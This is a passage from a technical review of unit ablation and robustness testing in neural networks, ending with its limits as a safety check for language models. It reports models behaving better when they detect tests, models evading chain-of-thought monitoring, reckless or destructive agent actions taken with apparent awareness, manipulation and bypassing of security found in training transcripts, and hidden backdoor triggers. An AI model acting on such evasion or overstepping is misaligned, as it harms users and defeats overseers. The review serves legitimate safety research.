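For each image, they measured how far this moved the output of each filter. In one ResNet-50 network, fragile filters made up 37% of the layer, yet on average they moved further than null filters for about 89% of the images. (The results section attributes these figures to a network trained on MNIST for 10 passes through the data, and the conclusion to one trained on CIFAR-10 for 50.)

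Pravin and colleagues conclude that the attack targets fragile filters, but the size of the filters could explain the result. A filter's output before any nonlinear step is a weighted sum of pixels, so moving each pixel by ε changes that output by at most:

ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The sum is the filter's incoming strength. Tripling a filter's weights triples both its usual output and the change that an attack causes, and removing a filter with a larger output will often do more damage too. Pravin and colleagues did not scale the distances by the filters' normal activation, so the overlap may only reflect the size of the filters' weights. A big change in a filter's output also doesn't show that the change caused the wrong answer. One could test that by restoring the filter's normal output during an attack and checking whether the right answer returns.

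Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how much each unit's behaviour changes between normal and hostile inputs. They report that training on hostile examples makes networks more robust and reduces this sensitivity. This result is better evidence that stable units help against attacks, but they measured sensitivity by changing the inputs, not by removing units, so a network could have very stable units and still depend entirely on a few of them.

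The theoretical case for a link rests on the data Jacobian, the set of slopes that describe how the outputs change as each input changes. El Mhamdi and colleagues treat an input as if it were a unit in layer zero. Suppose that each input xᵢ independently fails, becoming zero, with a small probability p. One failure changes an output y by approximately −xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ, the same estimate that gradient rankings use for ablation. The variance of the resulting error Δ is therefore:

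Var(Δ) ≈ p × Σᵢ (xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ)²

An attacker who can change only input i, by at most d, can move the output by about d × |∂y/∂xᵢ|. Since that input's term in the sum cannot exceed the total, the damage from random failures limits the damage from the attack:

largest change from attacking input i ≤ d × √[Var(Δ) / (p × xᵢ²)]

The bound is approximate and requires that:

- the network's output changes smoothly with its inputs
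- failures are so rare that two at once hardly matter
- each input is a small part of the whole
- the attacker changes one input by a small amount

If an image has 784 pixels, each with the value 0.5, and p is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0001, then changing one pixel by 0.1 can move the output by at most about 0.02. But the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel. If all 784 slopes are the same size, each is about 0.007, and changing every pixel by 0.1 in the most harmful direction moves the output by about 0.56. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover an attacker who controls more than one input.

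The bound also doesn't cover changes to black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. If xᵢ is already zero, its failure changes nothing, so the bound becomes infinite and sets no limit on what an attacker could do by brightening that pixel.

The link is weaker still for units inside the network. By the chain rule, an output's slope with respect to an input depends on two sets of slopes:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂y/∂aₖ) × (∂aₖ/∂xᵢ)

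The sum runs over the units k of one hidden layer. Ablating those units gives some information about how strongly the output depends on them (∂y/∂aₖ), but none about how strongly they depend on the input (∂aₖ/∂xᵢ). A network could withstand the loss of any hidden unit and still be easy to fool because a tiny change to the image changes the activations of hundreds of units at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues' main experiments measured how failures, not attacks, affect small networks, so they do not test this part of the argument.

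The same theory applies more naturally to noise. If every pixel receives small independent noise with standard deviation σ, the output's variance is about σ² × Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)². The effect of random pixel failures depends on the same slopes, ∂y/∂xᵢ. Blur, fog and unfamiliar camera angles change many pixels in a coordinated way, so the formula does not cover them. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* does not test them either. Its abstract mentions an "adversarial attack", but its tests remove or alter links and leave the images unchanged.

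The strength of the evidence varies by type of robustness:

| Kind of robustness | Evidence for a link with ablation | Strength | Better direct test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data of the same kind | Random ablation curves tracked accuracy on new images, but dropout can break the link | Moderate for similar image networks | Accuracy on unseen examples |
| Data from a different source | Morcos and colleagues left this open | None | Accuracy on data from that source |
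| Units that go silent | Ablation reproduces the fault | Strong if the test removes the same units at the same time | Disabling components on the actual hardware |
| Flipped bits | Some weak points may coincide, but a flip can create a huge value | Weak | Injecting flips by bit, layer and stage of processing |
| Pruning | Removing weak links or low-degree units did little harm | Strong for weakest-first removal, weak for hub removal | Pruning to the intended size and retesting |
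| Quantisation | Image networks tolerated weight noise, and self-repair hid rounding damage in one small model | Weak | Running the quantised model on the intended tasks |
| Noisy inputs | Theory links small independent noise to random pixel failures | Weak | Adding realistic noise, blur and other distortions |
| Hostile inputs | Fragile filters moved more under attack, and a bound covers changes to one input | Weak | Attacks designed for the network and any defences it has |

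## What node-level checks can say about safety

A developer might cite a hub-ablation test as evidence that a language model keeps working when damaged, that its refusals depend on only a few units, or that it will not behave harmfully. The usual test measures perplexity and accuracy, so it bears only on the first claim. The other two need different evidence, and removing units cannot settle whether a model will behave harmfully.

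### Damage, refusals and harmful behaviour

Perplexity on web text and accuracy on MMLU can stay the same while a model's refusals change, because neither test contains requests that the model ought to refuse. A model could therefore be structurally very robust by these measures and still lose its safeguards when the same units fail.

Counting only harmful answers can make a broken model look safe. A model that answers every prompt with a string of backslashes would get a perfect score, so the experimenter also has to check that the damaged model still answers harmless questions usefully. Automated scoring may miss the problem, because language models that judge safety rely heavily on surface cues such as whether the answer is a refusal, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). Refusal can depend on very few units, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points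 out that this does not make safety as a whole a separate filter.

Refusing harmful requests is also only part of behaving safely, especially for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with access to files, email or other software. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes a colleague's backups. The request was harmless, so the agent had no reason to refuse it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) judges an agent's action by whether it accomplished the task, stayed within the authority the user granted, and resisted hostile control. A score based on refusing or complying doesn't measure whether the agent stayed within that authority, so a model could keep refusing harmful requests with any thousand units switched off and still delete the backups.

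### Copying activations from a safer model

Some researchers have looked for units tied to safe behaviour in order to strengthen it. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions each of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained further to avoid harmful answers. The training only rescaled activations in the feed-forward blocks and left the original weights unchanged, so each hidden unit had a clear counterpart in the other version.

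They ran both versions on the same text and scored each hidden unit k by how much its activation differed:

cₖ = √[average over t of (aₖ(t) − a′ₖ(t))²]

Here aₖ(t) is the unit's activation at token t in the less safe version and a′ₖ(t) is its activation in the safer one. The researchers called the 20,000 highest-scoring units safety neurons. These made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of all units, depending on the model.

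To test these units, Chen and colleagues copied activations instead of removing them. At each token, they ran the safer version on the text so far, put its values for the 20,000 units into the less safe version, and let the less safe version choose the next token. They repeated this until the answer was complete. A separate model then scored the answers for harm, with lower scores for safer answers. The table gives the results on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers:

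| Model | Before safety training | With 20,000 units copied | After safety training | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report recovering over 90% of the safer version's performance. For Gemma, that is true only if one divides −12.6 by −13.6 to get 93%, a ratio that depends on where the scale puts its zero. The share of the gap closed avoids this problem. On HarmBench, another set of prompts, copying the units closed 81%, 82% and 71% of the gap in the three models. It raised perplexity by at most 0.1 in all three, so it improved safety with almost no loss of general ability.

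Copying 20,000 random units, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. The choice of units clearly mattered, but the control did not match the size of the change. The safety neurons were by definition the units whose activations differed most between the two versions, so copying them altered the network far more than copying random ones did. The training method also changed only the feed-forward blocks, so the experiment could not have shown that safe behaviour depended on changes to the attention heads' weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training all the weights might give a different result.

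"Safety neurons" are named for what they do as a group, and few have an obvious connection with safety individually. Chen and colleagues found that one of the top units in Llama-2-7B made words about food more likely, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. About 15,000 of the units also ranked highly when the researchers trained the model to be helpful instead of harmless. Giving these shared units their activations from the helpful version made the safer version more helpful and less safe in all three models. The same units therefore contribute to both helpfulness and safety, with different activations for each.

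Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the safety neurons' activations to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be harmful. The classifier was right 79.4% of the time on average on sets of prompts it was not trained on. This is useful as a demonstration, but the classifier would raise many false alarms where harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and the classifier is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, 10,000 prompts would produce about 79 correct alarms and 2,039 false ones.

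### Why units cannot be treated as independent

Jung-Eun Kim, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University who also works on safety neurons, says in American Scientist's *Strengthening AI Guardrails* (2026) that everything in a network is connected, so "even if you ablate just one component, it can impact anything". She believes researchers know it is wrong to treat the components as independent but sometimes have to, because an experiment cannot control everything that is connected.

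Any study that scores units one at a time and then removes or freezes the top of the list makes this assumption in practice. The assumption can fail badly, as it would for the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which seem unimportant until all four are missing. Kim gives another example from her work on privacy. Her team hoped to separate the parts of a network that expose private training data from the parts that make it accurate, but found that a very small number of components did both. They therefore had to adjust the values of those components instead of suppressing them.

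### Protecting units during further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a particular use. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data are harmless. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, tried to prevent this by identifying the units most important to safe behaviour and freezing them, so that fine-tuning could change only the rest of the network. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers:

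| Stage | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% |
| After fine-tuning, nothing frozen | 16.1% |
| After fine-tuning, smaller set of units frozen | 7.2% |
| After fine-tuning, larger set frozen | 4.5% |

Freezing the smaller set prevented 56% of the increase and freezing the larger set prevented 73%. Neither came close to preserving the original behaviour. Even with the larger set frozen, the figure was 4.5%, 15 times the original 0.3%. The larger set covered about 72% of the network, including every unit that Li and Kim class as "complex", meaning that the unit contributes to both safety and general ability. Fine-tuning can change the model less when so much of it is frozen, which could reduce the harm regardless of which units were chosen. Freezing a random 72% would show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of units.

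Other experiments with freezing have had conflicting results. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety and one, by Wei and colleagues in 2024, in which it did not stop deliberate fine-tuning attacks. Such attacks are a harder test than accidental damage from ordinary training data, because an attacker can choose data to undo the safeguards. Training the located units instead of freezing them also has some support. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), training only these units worked better than training the same share of random units in the same layers.

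Protecting the right units requires a list that does not depend much on the prompts used to make it. Li and colleagues tested this with four published methods. For the one that works at the level of units, they made ten lists for each of four models, each from a different set of harmful questions, and measured:

overlap = number of units on all ten lists / number of units on at least one list

The overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62, but it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 when the researchers left out the units that also ranked highly for ordinary questions. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable set of safety units.

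This measure is strict, however, because every unit that is on some lists but not all of them lowers the overlap. Suppose each of the ten lists has 100 units, with 90 on every list and 10 on that list only. The overlap is 90/(90 + 100), or 0.47, although any two lists share 90% of their units. If the lists are of equal length, the units common to all ten could therefore make up about 50% to 90% of each list at an overlap of 0.48, and about 15% to 62% at 0.14.

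Nine of the ten sets of questions came from one source. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the set from a different source last reduced it by 23.7%. Questions from the same source therefore produced more similar lists than questions from different sources. When Chen and colleagues kept the data the same and repeated their training from five random starting points, the lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. A method can give very repeatable results on one dataset and still miss units that matter for other kinds of harm.

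### A behaviour that returned after removal

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested whether removing a behaviour from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, has a lasting effect. Kapelko defined deception as producing a false statement when the prompt asks for one, so a model that gave a "deceptive" answer was following instructions. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements for the experiment.

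Kapelko removed features (patterns of activation across many units) instead of single units, and used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them in the feed-forward blocks of two layers. Each feature received a deception score:

score = highest activation on false statements / average activation on true statements

In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, with a limit on how far perplexity could rise, then fine-tuned the model for five passes through the false statements and measured the score again. Over ten cycles, the deception score dropped after every removal and returned to its starting level or higher after every round of training. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general command of language.

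The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The training used only false statements, so it taught the model the behaviour that the ablation had targeted. The model's recovery shows that it could relearn the task, much as the image classifiers that Meyes and colleagues retrained recovered after losing most of a layer's filters. The recovery does not show that the behaviour would have returned under ordinary training.

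The deception score also measures activations, not how often the model produced false statements. Because it compares a maximum with an average, it can be high for features that have nothing to do with falsehood. A feature that averages 0.5 and peaks at 10 on both true and false statements scores 20, even though it does not distinguish between them.

The rise in perplexity also does not show that the removed features were needed for ordinary language. Most of the rise occurred during the training, and training on 1,000 narrow examples could have raised perplexity on its own. Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features for comparison would have strengthened the evidence. Repeating the training with no features removed would have been just as useful.

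DistilGPT-2 is also a poor guide to current models. The largest model that Qin and colleagues tested has almost 900 times as many parameters, and DistilGPT-2 had no safety training that could have been removed or restored. A larger model might relearn a removed behaviour more easily because it has more spare capacity, or the behaviour might depend on fewer units. The study can't show which, but it does illustrate why it is sensible to test for a removed behaviour again after any further training.

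### Behaviours too rare for the test

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 prompts, and a developer wants to know whether ablating some units changes this. If the behaviour occurs independently with probability p on each prompt, the chance of seeing no cases in n prompts is:

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The test will usually find nothing in the intact model, and it will often find nothing in the ablated model even if the ablation made the behaviour more common:

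| True rate after ablation | Chance that 1,000 prompts show no cases |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (no change) | 90% |
| 2 in 10,000 (doubled) | 82% |
| 10 in 10,000 (ten times as common) | 37% |

The test will therefore probably find no cases before or after the ablation, whether the ablation did nothing, eliminated the behaviour or doubled its frequency. But a model that handles 10 million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

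A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires about 30,000 prompts, and showing that ablation affected it requires more. Suppose the intact model does it five times in 50,000 prompts and the ablated model never does it in another 50,000. If ablation had made no difference, each of the five cases would have been equally likely to occur in either run, so the chance of all five occurring in the intact run would have been 1 in 32, or about 3%. That would be reasonable evidence of a reduction. If ablation only halved the rate, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) would require roughly 470,000 prompts for each version.

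Finding prompts that bring out the behaviour more often would reduce these numbers. If it occurs on one in 20 of them, 1,000 prompts would produce about 50 cases, enough to show a large change. But the result would apply only to those prompts, and the model might produce the same behaviour on others through a different mechanism.

### Hidden triggers

Some behaviours don't appear in ordinary tests because they depend on a specific cue. For example, someone who tampered with the training data could teach a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is five tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, so random prompts will practically never include it.

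Hub ablation can miss a unit whose activation is zero unless a particular phrase appears. If no test prompt contains the phrase, setting the unit to zero doesn't change the output. The unit also can't rank as a hub in a correlation graph built from those prompts, because its activation is constant. It might still rank highly by the sum of its weights, but the test wouldn't show why it mattered.

Models can also respond to cues that nobody planted. According to Fattahi (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries backed, describes models learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, an ablation experiment on such prompts measures only how the units affect its behaviour in tests. More realistic prompts help, but the experimenter can't easily confirm that they are realistic enough.

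### Access, size and later changes

Removing units requires access to the model's internal activations or its weights. Customers who can only send prompts to a closed model and read the answers cannot run the test, so they have to rely on the developer or on an outside evaluator with special access. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but other people can also change it after the test.

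Behaviours that depend on many units are also hard to test this way. Even the relatively small set that Chen and colleagues found has 20,000 units, so removing ten would take out only one in 2,000. If each unit contributes a little, that would probably leave the model's answers unchanged, as would removing any other ten. Such a result would be reassuring about single failures but would not show where the behaviour comes from. Self-repair could also hide the units' role. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that freezing might fail because other units take over the function of the frozen ones.

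A result also applies only to the model version tested. Li and Kim fine-tuned a model on a dataset that was not designed to do harm, and harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, so an earlier safety check would have been badly out of date. Weak points can carry over to related models, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct shares its critical neurons with two of them. Experimenters can't tell in advance which results will carry over, so they have to repeat the test for each release.

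### How developers intervene inside their models

AI companies do use internal interventions in safety testing, but the published examples mostly involve directions across many units, not single units. A direction v is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. To strengthen or weaken whatever the direction represents, researchers add a multiple of it to the model's running vector h:

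h′ = h + αv

Strengthening the pattern with a positive α or weakening it with a negative α is called steering. Changing a single coordinate is the special case in which v is zero in every other coordinate. Steering suits a concept that is spread over many units that also have other functions.

Anthropic used such an intervention to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaves well partly because it detects that it is being tested. The alignment assessment in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, covers this evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The main increases were in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a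 business gives a model.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or recognising a possible test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. The intervention by itself does not distinguish between these. It was also incomplete, since according to thezvi it made the model mention testing less often but had little effect on its unstated awareness of testing. The equivalent of a matched control would be to steer along random directions of the same length, which would show whether any disturbance of this size makes the model behave worse.

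Developers also read internal activations without changing them. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview card in *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%. This turned up cases of manipulation and of bypassing security measures. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activations indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Neither finding depended on removing units or on how well connected they were.

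Demand for internal checks may grow as other methods become less reliable. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade such monitoring when instructed to, and stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. This supports examining activations in general but gives no special reason to examine hubs.

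### Finding single points of failure

Unit-level tests can still be useful to a developer, even though they cannot show that a model is harmless. If losing three units ruins every answer, it helps a developer to know that before a hospital or a factory depends on the model, whatever the cause. A single reproducible failure shows that a weak point exists, but no number of successful trials can rule out others.

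The same applies to safeguards. Engineers often rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether this approach suits AI, and cites Neel Nanda's view that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is best used as one layer among several. The benefit depends on the protections failing independently. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate detector each fail on 1% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of requests. But if a shared cause disables both on 0.2% of requests, and their other failures are independent, the joint rate is:

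0.002 + 0.008 × 0.008 ≈ 0.0021

That is about 0.21%, or 21 times as high. Chen and colleagues' detector could have this weakness, because it reads the activations of units that also influence whether the model gives a harmful answer. A fault in those units might make the model less safe and also prevent the detector from picking up the change. A developer could test for this by disturbing small groups of units and checking whether the model and the detector fail on the same requests. If they do, a detector that runs on a separate model would be a better second layer of protection.
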